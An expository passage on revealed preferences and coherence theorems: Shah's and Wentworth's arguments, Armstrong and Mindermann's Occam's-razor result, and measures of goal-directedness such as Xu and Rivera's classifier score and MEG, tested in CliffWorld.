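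Without a bonus, a person has no reason to select a task that is worse than another on the menu, but also no reason to list every task that ties for best, so the selection may leave out some of the best tasks. With a bonus, the person has a reason to include all of them, but may also include a slightly worse task for the money. If the two selections are the same, they contain all the best tasks and no others.

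The two selections coincided on every menu for 18% of participants, and for another 40% they at least set limits on which tasks were best. More than half of all selections contained several tasks. Even without a bonus, only 15% of participants always selected a single task, which suggests ties are common when people have a way to express them. For the other participants, Bouacida used the selections made with the one-cent bonus as an approximation, but acknowledged that it is hard in practice to check whether a bonus is small enough.

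## Requiring unequal values over final states

Economists can test whether a consumer maximises utility because they decide beforehand that utility may depend only on the quantities of goods. If utility may depend on everything that has happened, including the agent's own actions, any behaviour fits some utility function. AI safety researchers disagree about what follows from this.

### Utility over complete histories

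The dispute began with the "coherence" argument that an agent is following a dominated strategy if its choices don't fit expected utility maximization. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation. People can't expect to spot such mistakes in an AI system much smarter than they are, because the system could spot them too. They should therefore expect it to look like an expected utility maximizer, which many researchers consider dangerous.

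Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replies that everything looks like a maximizer of expected utility. Let h be the history so far, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy takes action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The agent collects 1 at every step, and an agent that acts differently collects less. This is the indicator reward with histories in place of states. (It assumes that the agent can't prolong its life by departing from the policy. If it can, the utility has to stay at 0 after the first departure.)

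Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter A, and an agent that follows a randomly generated list with one action for each possible history. None of them seems to have a goal, yet each perfectly maximizes its own U. Shah adds that such an agent could be intelligent, since it might contain an accurate model of the world that never affects its actions.

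He also asks whether this makes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem empty. By that theorem, an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain axioms maximizes the expectation of some utility function. If nothing is random, the axioms require only that preferences be transitive, and an observer can meet that requirement by ranking the history that occurred above those that didn't. The theorem can be more interesting if the outcomes are states of the world at a particular time. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system cares only about such states, which can't capture everything people care about.

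He disputes only the inference from an agent's intelligence to its having goals. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, but that is a fact about the people who build robots and doesn't follow from a theorem about rational choice.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts the construction and agrees that every object maximizes some utility function. It argues, however, that if modelling an object as a utility maximizer is a good idea for you, its behaviour will seem goal-directed to you. Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) objects that coherence requires more than an observer being able to rationalize the agent's behaviour.

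### Value only on the final state

Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, restricts what utility may depend on and proves that some behaviour can then be explained only by indifference. The agent makes a fixed number of moves with deterministic results. It sees the current state, and its choice may also depend on the time. Utility depends only on the final state. If all final states have the same utility, every policy is optimal, so Wentworth calls that case trivial.

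His example is an agent that can move from any state to any other but always stays put. Because it never leaves one state for another, each state must be at least as good as the rest, so all of them must have the same value. In the two-state environment, this is the "always stay" policy.

The general proof works backwards from the end. Let V(s, t) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach if it is in state s after t moves. After the last move, V is simply the value of the state. Before that,

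V(s, t) = the highest V(s′, t + 1) among the states s′ that the agent can reach in one move

A policy is optimal exactly when every move leads to a state with the highest V on offer.

Suppose two states both offer A and B as the next state, and the policy goes to A from one of them and to B from the other. The first choice requires V(A, t) ≥ V(B, t) and the second requires V(B, t) ≥ V(A, t), so the two values must be equal. Wentworth calls this an inconsistent revealed preference, much as in consumer theory.

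Under an optimal policy, V(A, t) is the value of the final state the agent reaches after passing through A, and likewise for B. The reversed choice therefore forces two final states to have equal values, unless both routes end in the same final state. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z, so when a chain of these equalities includes every final state, all final states must have the same value.

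Choices at different times can conflict too. Suppose the agent makes two moves and can leave A for B but never return. Its policy is to leave A on the first move, but to stay at A if it is there on the second. Under the first rule, the agent ends at B when it could have ended at A, so B must be worth at least as much as A. The second rule requires A to be worth at least as much as B. Together they force the two values to be equal, though either rule alone would allow unequal values.

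An observer who watched this agent start at A would see it leave at once and end at B, as if it preferred B. The conflicting choice never happens, because the agent is never at A for the second move. The theorem therefore applies to an observer who knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it doesn't reach.

### Which policies pass

Wentworth also proves the converse, that every other policy is optimal for some values that are not all equal. Final states that must have equal values form one class. For any two classes, the policy always picks the same one when it chooses between them. These preferences can't form a cycle, because the classes in a cycle would need equal values and so would already be one class. We can therefore number the classes 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that the policy always picks the class with the higher number. If each final state's value is the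 number of its class, the policy is optimal.

Many policies are still optimal for some reward that meets this requirement. If the agent's last move never leads to some final state, we can give that state a value of 0 and all the others 1, and the policy is optimal. A policy can fail only if its last moves, taken from different states, together reach every final state.

If the agent can always move to any state, a policy meets the requirement when it never moves to at least one state on its last move, and fails otherwise. The failing policies make up half of all policies with two states, 22% with three, and about one in 2,800 with ten. The requirement rules out some policies, but a policy drawn at random in a larger environment would almost certainly meet it.

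Unequal values also don't guarantee that the agent's choices matter. Imagine two buildings with no passage between them, each containing rooms A and B, and an agent that always stays where it is. For staying to be optimal in every room, A and B must have equal value within each building, but the two buildings can have different values. If the rooms in the first building have value 1 and those in the second have value 0, the policy passes, but every other policy is also optimal under these values. To exclude this case, the observer has to require different values for two final states that the agent can choose between.

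### The two-state example over several moves

In the usual two-state environment, a time-dependent policy assigns one of the four rules ("always stay", "always switch", "go to A", "go to B") to each move. There are 16 such policies for two moves and 64 for three.

If ending at A is worth more than ending at B, the last rule must be "go to A". Before the last move, the agent can still reach A from either position, so V is the same at both and every earlier action ties with its alternative. If B is worth more, the last rule must be "go to B", and the earlier moves are again free. So half of all policies are optimal for some pair of unequal values, however many moves there are.

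With a single move, "go to A" and "go to B" are each the unique optimum under suitable values, but with two or more moves, no policy is uniquely optimal under any values. Requiring a unique optimum would therefore rule out even an agent that heads for A on both of two moves, although it clearly prefers A. The requirement is too strong, because a policy can be optimal under unequal values without being the only optimal policy.

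Some odd cases meet the looser requirement. For example, an agent that follows any rules at all for its first nineteen moves and then goes to A on the twentieth counts as a maximizer of the final value.

These ties depend on switching being perfectly reliable. Suppose switching fails one time in a hundred, while staying always works. If A is worth more, the agent should go there early, since waiting until the last move risks a failure. "Go to A" on every move is then the only optimal policy, and "go to B" on every move is the only optimal policy if B is worth more. With two moves, the number of policies that fit unequal values falls from 8 to 2, and the other 14 fit only equal values.

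### What the value may depend on

Wentworth points out that the result no longer holds if earlier steps can carry rewards. An observer can then add the policy's indicator reward, scaled up enough to outweigh all later rewards.

He compares this to electric fields. Any field can arise from some arrangement of charges, but far fewer fields are possible in a vacuum. Likewise, the theorem restricts behaviour only in the stretches where nothing the agent does is rewarded directly.

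Restricting values to final states isn't enough unless uniform values are also excluded, because they fit every policy. Earlier in 2024, in an online discussion about measuring coherence, Wentworth gave an agent that always switches as an example of behaviour that no values over final states explain. He added that indifference could still count as compatible with any policy, but that a non-triviality requirement easily deals with this. A non-triviality requirement isn't enough on its own either, because Shah's utility function is far from constant and so meets the requirement.

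How much the combination excludes depends on what the value can be a function of. The counts below are for two moves in the original two-state environment, which has 16 policies.

| The value may depend on | Policies that fit a non-trivial value | Policies that can be the unique optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Final position | 8 | 0 |
| Position after each move | 12 | 4 |
| Final position and last action | 16 | 8 |
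| Position and action at each move | 16 | 16 |
| Complete history, valued at the end | 16 | 16 |

In the second row, the only policies that fail are those that use just "always stay" and "always switch". In the third, every policy passes because there are four final states, such as "at A, having just stayed", and the agent's last move can reach only two of them. In the last row, the value of a history can be the number of moves on which the agent followed its policy, which makes Shah's utility function a function of the final state.

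### Histories folded into the final state

The last row corresponds to an objection in the comments on Wentworth's post, where a reader asks about a utility that adds the value of the state at some intermediate time to the value of the final state. If every later state keeps a record of the intermediate one, this sum depends only on the final state, and the theorem should apply. Wentworth replies that the theorem extends to such cases, and to sparse rewards generally, but is informative only where there is plenty of "empty space" without rewards.

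The reader's example shows the problem with recording more in the state. An agent can enter a building by the front or side door and then choose between two prize rooms. If only the final room matters, no agent with unequal values goes to room A from the front door and to room B from the side door. But the state could also include the route, with a bonus of 3 for having walked straight ahead. "Room A from the front door" and "room A from the side door" are then different final states. The agent never faces the same choice twice, so it can't contradict itself. Wentworth agreed with this account.

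Another reader describes an environment where the theorem is empty even without such a record. The agent always starts in the same state, and no two routes lead to the same state, so the possible moves form a tree. Any path is then the only way, and so the best way, to reach its final state. Wentworth calls this "Technically correct".

The physical world may be such a tree. The laws of physics are reversible, so with a complete description of the world in 2050, one could in principle tell whether someone had ever used their little finger, perhaps from the exact speeds of air molecules. Strictly speaking, then, a wish never to use that finger is a preference about the state of the world in 2050. The reader who raises this point considers it an irrelevant technicality, because different routes do lead to the same endpoint as far as anyone can measure. Wentworth answers that the theorem assumes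 an agent that observes the whole state at every step. No real agent observes individual molecules, so a theory for this case needs to include uncertainty.

### What the theorem assumes about the agent

Another objection is that the theorem starts with values on final states, whereas coherence theorems usually start with preferences and have to prove that a utility function represents them. Wentworth counts it as an advantage that his proof needs no adversary who exploits the agent by selling it a circle of trades, each of which it prefers to the last. The objector replies that he could leave out such trades only because he skipped the proof that a utility function represents the agent's preferences, which is the step that needs them.

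Wentworth answers that he has a different starting point. He wants to describe a distant part of the world as being under optimization, which he equates with maximizing some utility function over that part. He then uses the theorem to check whether a given policy could be doing the optimizing. On this reading, the theorem tests for one kind of goal but gives no reason to expect agents to have goals of that kind, so Wentworth's answer does not refute Shah's argument.

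Wentworth concludes that any system maximizes some utility function, but that for most systems this function mainly concerns things close to them in time and space. He adds that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must approximately maximize a utility function over things far away. The two-state example, in which the last move alone decides the result, shows that passing the test is weak evidence of such planning.

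He also lists what the proof doesn't cover. Random results of actions are easy to add. But the proof fails if the agent is unsure which state it is in, because it can't then act on that state's value. Such an agent may also want to store information for later, and the observer would have to infer its beliefs along with its values.

According to Wentworth, exact optimality matters less. If the agent may fall short of the optimum by up to ε, a reversed choice implies that two values differ by at most ε rather than that they are equal. But excluding only uniform values is then not enough. With values of ε at A and 0 at B, every policy in the two-state example comes within ε of the optimum, so "always stay" passes again. The observer has to require that the values differ by more than ε, which brings back a number like the required margin β.

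Small differences can also accumulate along a chain. For example, an agent with one move left in a row of eleven rooms might always stay in its current room rather than go next door. Each room may then be worth ε more than the one before, so the first and last rooms can differ in value by 10ε.

### Who decides which states are final

The theorem doesn't specify the list of final states or the time at which they count. One reader of Wentworth's post argues that the observer must have some interesting set of resources in mind, because otherwise any short-sighted maximizer can be redescribed as a long-term one. Wentworth replies that his theorem needs no notion of resources, only of space and time, to give "far away" a meaning. The reader answers that if the observer may describe the possible states freely, any system still optimizes something, because the observer can pick a description under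 which the system's actual distant effects score best. Space and time are a weaker assumption than a list of resources, but they don't determine which final states to use. As the third row of the table shows, "always stay" passes once the final state records the agent's last action.

A natural list can also exclude a sensible goal. In the two-state example, someone who wants to end the day where they began will always stay, but no values on A and B can express that wish.

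In practice, a system's designers might decide what goes on the list. Wentworth thinks it is easy to argue that people will train AI systems to use resources such as money efficiently, because people care about them and can measure them. He no longer relies on that argument and prefers the one about distance. The same reader doubts that a system trained this way must maximize a resource, since it can have the preferences people want about the resource without maximizing it.

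The choice of final time matters just as much. Suppose an agent in the two-state environment follows "go to A" on even-numbered moves and "go to B" on odd-numbered ones. If the observer counts the state after ten moves as final, the policy is optimal only if A is worth at least as much as B, so any unequal values that fit the policy favour A. If the observer counts the state after eleven moves instead, any unequal values that fit favour B.

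## Choosing by simplicity and scoring goal-directedness

The indicator reward and Shah's utility function pass many of the tests so far, but both look contrived because each is a copy of the agent's policy. An observer could reject such explanations by using Occam's razor, choosing the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this approach fails when the observer must also infer how rational the agent is.

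### Planners

The methods so far fix the link between reward and behaviour in advance by assuming that the agent maximizes reward either exactly or noisily. People deviate from both assumptions in systematic ways, for example by forgetting things or planning only a few steps ahead, so Armstrong and Mindermann treat the link as a second unknown. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it captures all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner p and a reward R are compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so watching the agent for longer adds no information.

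Every reward is then compatible with every policy π, because some planner returns π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward, so a machine that tries to serve the agent's interests can do badly. Whatever it does, there is some reward under which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

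For "always stay" in the two-state example, three of the compatible pairs are

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Returns "always stay" whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for staying, 0 for switching |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for staying, 0 for switching |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate, and the same three pairs exist for any deterministic policy. The top row is a new version of the constant reward. Earlier, a zero reward left the agent's choice open, but a planner must return one definite policy, so the observer now writes the policy into the planner. In the middle row, the observer writes the policy into the reward instead, as an indicator reward. In the bottom row, the agent dislikes staying and always does what it dislikes most.

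The reversal in the bottom row also works for sensible explanations. "Go to A and remain" can come from a perfect maximizer with a reward of 1 at A and 0 at B, or from a perfect minimizer with a reward of −1 at A and 0 at B.

Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't help here. The agent described earlier, which always stayed in one environment and always tried to switch in another, could not be maximizing any non-constant reward. But a planner that ignores its reward can be paired with any reward and still fit this agent's behavior, because the policy it returns can specify an action for each environment.

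### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a given programming language that outputs a description of the object.

1. Any compatible pair determines the policy, because applying the planner to the reward gives π. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
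2. A short program turns the policy into each degenerate pair. It needs an instruction such as "return π and ignore the input" or "return 1 if the action is the one π takes, and 0 otherwise", plus a zero or a loop that finds the largest of several numbers.
3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c is the length of these conversions.

Similarly, reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward changes the length by at most c, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent's reward from its opposite.

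This puts the degenerate pairs near the minimum. The razor selects them over the right answer only if the right answer is longer, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture with mostly qualitative support. A pair that matches human judgement has to state the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Much of this information is also missing from the policy. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so choosing one verdict makes the description longer.

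The conjecture could be false. If a person's behaviour comes from a reward and a planner in their head, the shortest description of the policy may specify both. The sensible pair would then be among the simplest, and the degenerate pairs could at best tie with it. Whether a difference of c bits counts as a tie depends on how the observer uses the difference. A common rule halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce the weight about a thousandfold.

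But changing the programming language can shift lengths by ten bits or any other number. Armstrong and Mindermann note that in some language the sensible pair is written as the single character "0". In ordinary prediction this freedom matters less as data accumulate, because wrong hypotheses eventually make wrong predictions. Here all the compatible pairs predict the same behaviour, so more data cannot correct a bad choice of language. The best defence of using an ordinary language is that the conversions take only a few lines in it, and someone would have to design a language to make them long.

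A reply posted online argues that Occam's razor may be enough after all, and the discussion of it compares the problem to physics. We explain the history of the world by laws and initial conditions, but we could also write down "laws" that produce the actual history whatever the initial conditions were. If the original argument shows that simplicity can't find people's preferences, it seems to show that simplicity can't find the laws of physics either. One answer is that the parallel holds but the argument is stronger for preferences, because it is doubtful that people have a reward in their heads that drives what they do. The simplest way to predict them may then involve no planner or reward, and an observer who insists on both anyway will get something degenerate.

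### Other measures of simplicity

Some proposed repairs change what counts as simple, for example by penalizing running time. Such a penalty seems to count against the indicator reward, because the greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one that earns 1. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the planner paired with the zero reward runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner can be nearly as fast if it is allowed to read the reward's program, because it can then recognize an indicator reward and run the policy inside it once.

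Limiting only the reward's complexity allows the zero reward, which is the simplest of all, and limiting only the planner's complexity allows the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow a mixture that ignores the reward in some states and uses an indicator reward in the others.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, which are claims about the planner or the reward that can't be inferred from behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share such assumptions. The methods in earlier sections make one whenever they treat the agent as an exact or noisy maximizer. This assumption excludes the planner that ignores its reward and the one that minimizes it, but it also leads the observer to misread anyone with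 a systematic bias.

Evidence from inside the agent could also help. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. For this hand the two rewards are exact opposites, and calling can be rational under both. She wants the money if her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, but she wants Bob to win if it estimates that chance from his manner and calls when it is below a half. Reading the program settles the question only if its variables represent what their names suggest.

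### Counting the rewards that fit

Another approach fixes the planner and counts how many rewards a policy is optimal for. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare two ways of producing a policy. One draws a reward at random, each entry independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, and takes a policy that is optimal for it. The other draws a policy at random, with all deterministic policies equally likely. The score is

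G(π) = P(π arises from a random reward) / P(π arises from a random draw of policies)

The definition allows the constant reward but gives it probability zero, because independent draws from a continuous range almost never give the same number twice. The constant reward therefore contributes nothing to the numerator of the score. It does appear in the denominator, which is based on a random draw of policies. Xu and Rivera describe this draw as their recipe with a zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. A score above 1 therefore means that the policy arises more often from random rewards than from a zero reward. The scores of all policies average 1.

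In the two-state example, a random state reward gives A the higher value half the time and B the other half. "Go to A and remain" and "go to B and remain" therefore each arise with probability ½. This is twice their ¼ probability in a random draw of policies, so each scores 2. The other two policies score 0.

If the reward may also depend on the action, four numbers are drawn instead of two. The scores then also depend on the discount factor γ. For γ = 0.5, the table uses normally distributed rewards, which make the probabilities easy to calculate.

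| Policy | State rewards | Action rewards, γ = 0.5 | Action rewards, γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A and remain | 2 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Go to B and remain | 2 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Always switch | 0 | 1.18 | 1 |

With γ = 0, the agent takes whichever action gives the larger immediate reward. Each action is equally likely to do so, so all policies are equally common and get the same score. With γ = 0.5, "always switch" moves from the bottom to the top. A large reward for leaving A makes switching more attractive in both states, because the agent has to return to A before it can collect the reward again. "Always stay" does badly because it is optimal only if neither state is much better than the other.

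Every deterministic policy still has its indicator reward, but that reward counts no more than any other single reward. The score depends on the share of all rewards that favour the policy, and the observer chooses how to draw rewards before seeing the policy. This is the strongest defence of the measure, since nobody can raise a policy's score by writing a reward for it afterwards.

The arbitrary choice is now the prior, meaning the distribution the rewards are drawn from, including what they may depend on. Drawing every entry independently treats all states and actions alike, but it doesn't settle what counts as a state. If the state also records the agent's last action, there are four states and 16 policies, and random state rewards behave like the action rewards in the third column. "Always stay" still arises with probability 0.13, but its probability in a random draw of policies is now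 1/16. Its score is 2.1, up from 0 when the state recorded only the position.

Xu and Rivera also want to give more weight to simple rewards, but without using a programming language. They draw rewards for only some of the transitions and set the rest to zero or nearly zero. Ties can return when many rewards are exactly zero, so in one experiment they gave the remaining states tiny random rewards. Another refinement counts policies that are close to optimal, since no real agent is exactly optimal for any non-trivial reward.

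### The classifier experiments

With 10 states and 4 actions there are about a million deterministic policies, too many to estimate each one's probability by drawing rewards. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier, a program that learns to tell which of the two ways produced a policy, with each equally likely beforehand. If the classifier gives a probability q that a policy came from a reward, the policy's score is q/(1 − q). A q of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and a q of 0.9 gives 9.

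They generated 10,000 environments of this size, with a discount factor of 0.9. All moves were deterministic, and in each state at least one action left the agent where it was. For half of the environments they drew a random number of rewards and computed the optimal policy. For the other half they drew the policy at random. The classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, had to tell the halves apart without seeing any rewards. They received various features of the policy:

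- the actions themselves, together with the environment's transitions
- how many steps the policy takes to fall into a repeating loop, and the length of the loop
- how many states the agent could reach next from the states it visits, and whether it stays put for ever

Whether the policy stays put was the most informative feature, followed by the number of reachable states and then the distance to the loop. Combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04, and the neural network did no better than the logistic regression. Policies that came from rewards stayed put less often and kept more options open, which agrees with the low score of "always stay" in the third column of the table. But the classifiers couldn't reliably tell policies optimal for sparse rewards from policies optimal for dense ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the weighting towards simple rewards makes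 a difference.

The result also depends on the kind of environment. When each action led to random next states with random probabilities, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 rewards and found that no policy was optimal for more than three of them, so the optimal policies looked almost evenly spread. This fits the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, which implies that for state rewards, each policy's score averages exactly 1 over all environments if every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. But the test is weak, because if these environments also had 10 states and 4 actions, a policy with a score of 20 would have turned up only 0.2 times on average in 10,000 draws.

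Xu and Rivera then moved to a simulated taxi with 500 states and 6 actions, where an agent must learn by trial and error. They trained 50 agents on rewards in 1% of the states and 50 on rewards in all of them, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. To test what the classifiers had learned, they took agents trained on the taxi's normal reward and altered 70 to 80 of each agent's actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the classifiers' ratings barely changed. Xu and Rivera count this as evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often the agent stays where it is, rather than consistent pursuit of a distant goal in the sense of Wentworth's theorem. They call these tests inconclusive.

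A further experiment used Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta. The researchers trained copies of it on mathematics problems, with a training signal from either every token (a word or piece of a word) or only one or ten random tokens per text. A classifier could tell from a copy's internal activations which signal the copy was trained with, even on problems the classifier had not been trained on. The experiment does not show whether a sparser signal makes a language model pursue goals, because it has no independent measure of goals to compare with the classifier's results.

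### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is defined for a given utility function U.

1. For every level of expected utility that some policy achieves, find the most random policy that achieves it.
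2. Among these policies, choose the one that best predicts the agent's actions.
3. Compare its predictions with those of a guesser who considers all actions equally likely.

In a Markov decision process the policies in step 1 are the soft-optimal policies of the noisy-choice model. They differ only in a number β (beta), which is 1 divided by the temperature τ and may also be negative. The score is

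MEG(π) = max over β of the expected sum, over all decisions, of log π_β(action | state) − log(1/k)

where k is the number of actions and the expectation is over the agent's own behaviour.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let the utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction uses β = log 2, which gives a probability of 80% to moving towards the cheese. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or log 2, the highest possible score for one decision between two actions. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

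A constant utility gives every policy the same expected utility. The most random policy with that expected utility is the uniform one, which predicts the agent's actions no better than guessing, so every agent scores 0. The same holds for every trivial reward, and for a utility that depends only on things the agent can't influence, such as the weather. MacDermott and colleagues therefore need no separate rule against these cases. This works because they assume, as the noisy-choice model does, that an indifferent agent is equally likely to choose any action.

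### Rescaling and reversing the utility

Multiplying the utility by a nonzero number, or adding a constant to it, leaves the score unchanged because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed, the score could change. At β = 1, the prediction for the mouse that always finds the cheese has an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling the utility raises this to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed.

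The invariance also means that the score, like the number of bits in Harwood and colleagues' theorem, doesn't measure how strong a preference is. An observer needs other evidence to tell whether the agent cares much about the cheese.

The multiplier β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese still scores 0.69 for liking it. A negative β corresponds to the anti-rational planner. MacDermott and colleagues defend this scoring because it measures how unlikely it is that the agent's performance is an accident, and consistently missing the cheese is no accident either. They mention that one could make the score negative for any policy that does worse than random.

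### When the utility function is unknown

If the observer doesn't know what the agent might want, they choose a class of utility functions and take the highest score any of them achieves. For utilities that depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three to try: liking the cheese, disliking it and being indifferent to it.

In the two-state example, suppose the agent makes a single move from a random start. The scores vary with what the utility is allowed to depend on.

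| Policy | New position | Action taken | Old position and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go to B | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always stay | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Always switch | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle columns give conflicting results for every deterministic policy. In the last column, the class is effectively unrestricted, and all four deterministic policies get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this result for an agent's own actions, and add that we would learn little from scoring a language model by the text it outputs.

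Without a restriction, the score measures how predictable the agent is, whatever it is doing. With the log-policy reward, the model exactly reproduces any policy that gives every action some probability. The best prediction of the agent is then the agent's own policy, and the score per decision is log k minus the entropy of the agent's choices. An agent that stays 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that always twitches gets the maximum.

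A theorem in the paper covers cases short of this extreme. If the agent's decisions affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent scores at least as high for the nearer outcome, provided the observer allows all utilities over each. An agent that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow, which helps an observer who can't wait a week to see the outcome. But high scores are also easier to get for nearby outcomes, so they are weaker evidence of a long-term plan.

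MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trivial result by leaving the agent's own actions out of the utility. The choice of variables is then arbitrary, and the strongest defence of it is that it often follows from the question being asked. Someone who suspects that a recommendation system is trying to change its users' preferences has reason to measure utilities over those preferences, even without knowing which direction the system favours. A high score is then evidence about the suspicion, but a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal, because its goal may concern something nobody measured. The score can also depend on how finely the observer records the outcome.

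### A test beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it one square further up than intended 30% of the time. The reward is 10 at the goal, −10 at the cliff and −1 elsewhere. They calculated scores for this reward and for the best utility over states that a small neural network could find. The first set of agents took a random action with some fixed probability and the best action otherwise.

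| Chance of a random action | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any state utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall as the agents become more random. They differ widely even for the best agent in the table, which takes the best action for the true reward at least 90% of the time. This is probably because the scoring assumes soft-optimal agents, which make fewer mistakes where mistakes lose more reward. These agents are as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else, so a utility that treats the cliff as less dangerous can explain their behavior better than the reward they were built to pursue.

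The second set of agents were optimal, but the researchers varied the size of the goal from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal | Score for the true reward | Best score found for any state utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach by accident, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The score for the true reward therefore mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly at four squares. The score for the best-fitting utility stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility that rewards only those squares predicts its path more precisely. An observer who reported this utility would attribute to the agent a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for.

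In the first row the search found a lower score than the true reward gives, although that reward depends only on the state. A search with a neural network can miss the best utility, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

Scores also depend on where the agent spends its time. Two policies that differ only in the starting state can lead to different parts of the environment and receive very different scores. A good score in one setting therefore doesn't guarantee that the same goal will predict the agent's behaviour in another.

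### Charging for the length of the utility function

MacDermott and colleagues mention penalizing complex utility functions as an alternative to leaving out the agent's actions. Xu and Rivera describe a definition by Vanessa Kosoy that does this. For a given utility function, it takes the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent and subtracts the complexity of the utility function from the complexity of that policy. The score is the largest such difference across all utility functions. It is high when a short goal accounts for behaviour that would otherwise need a long description.

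Constant utilities and indicator rewards both score about zero under this definition. Under a constant utility, every policy does as well as the agent's, including the simplest, so the difference is at most a few bits. Under an indicator reward, only the agent's own policy does as well, but the reward is about as long as the policy, so the difference is again about zero. These degenerate pairs cause no problem because the definition fixes what the agent does with its utility and compares two lengths instead of looking for the shortest pair.

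Nobody can compute this definition's score exactly, because that requires a search over all utility functions and all universal computing machines. The lengths again depend on the choice of programming language. Scores are also low in small environments. If an environment is finite and its rules are known, a short program can find the best policy by trying every possibility. The simplest good policy is then never much longer than the utility function, the rules and that program together, so even a perfect agent can't score much more than the combined length of the rules and the program.
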